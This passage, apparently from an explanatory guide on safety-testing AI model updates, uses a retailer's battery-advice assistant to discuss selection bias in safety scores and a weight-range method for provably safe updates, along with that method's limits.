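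The retailer should also test the whole assistant as customers will use it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that changes to a system's memory, tools or workflow can alter its behaviour even when the weights stay the same. It adds that developers shouldn't judge a new version by the scores they used to select it. If the retailer trained five versions and kept the one with the best safety score, that score would probably overstate its safety, because part of its lead over the others would be luck.

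Someone with access to the weights may be able to avoid some retesting by limiting how far an update can change them. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region around the current weights in which every model meets a chosen standard. In the simplest version, each weight gets a permitted range. If the range for one weight is 0.45 to 0.58 and training would move it to 0.62, the software sets it to 0.58. The updated model is then guaranteed to meet the standard, whatever data the developer used.

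This method avoids the limit that Bakman and colleagues proved because it relies on the model's weights, not just its answers. However, the guarantee covers only the standard the developer wrote down, and it has a small chance of failing because the developer can check that standard on only a finite sample of inputs. A small region may also leave too little room for the model to learn the new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used accuracy on earlier tasks as their standard, in experiments that included image recognition and hate speech detection. To use the method, the retailer would first have to express safe battery advice as a score that software could calculate.
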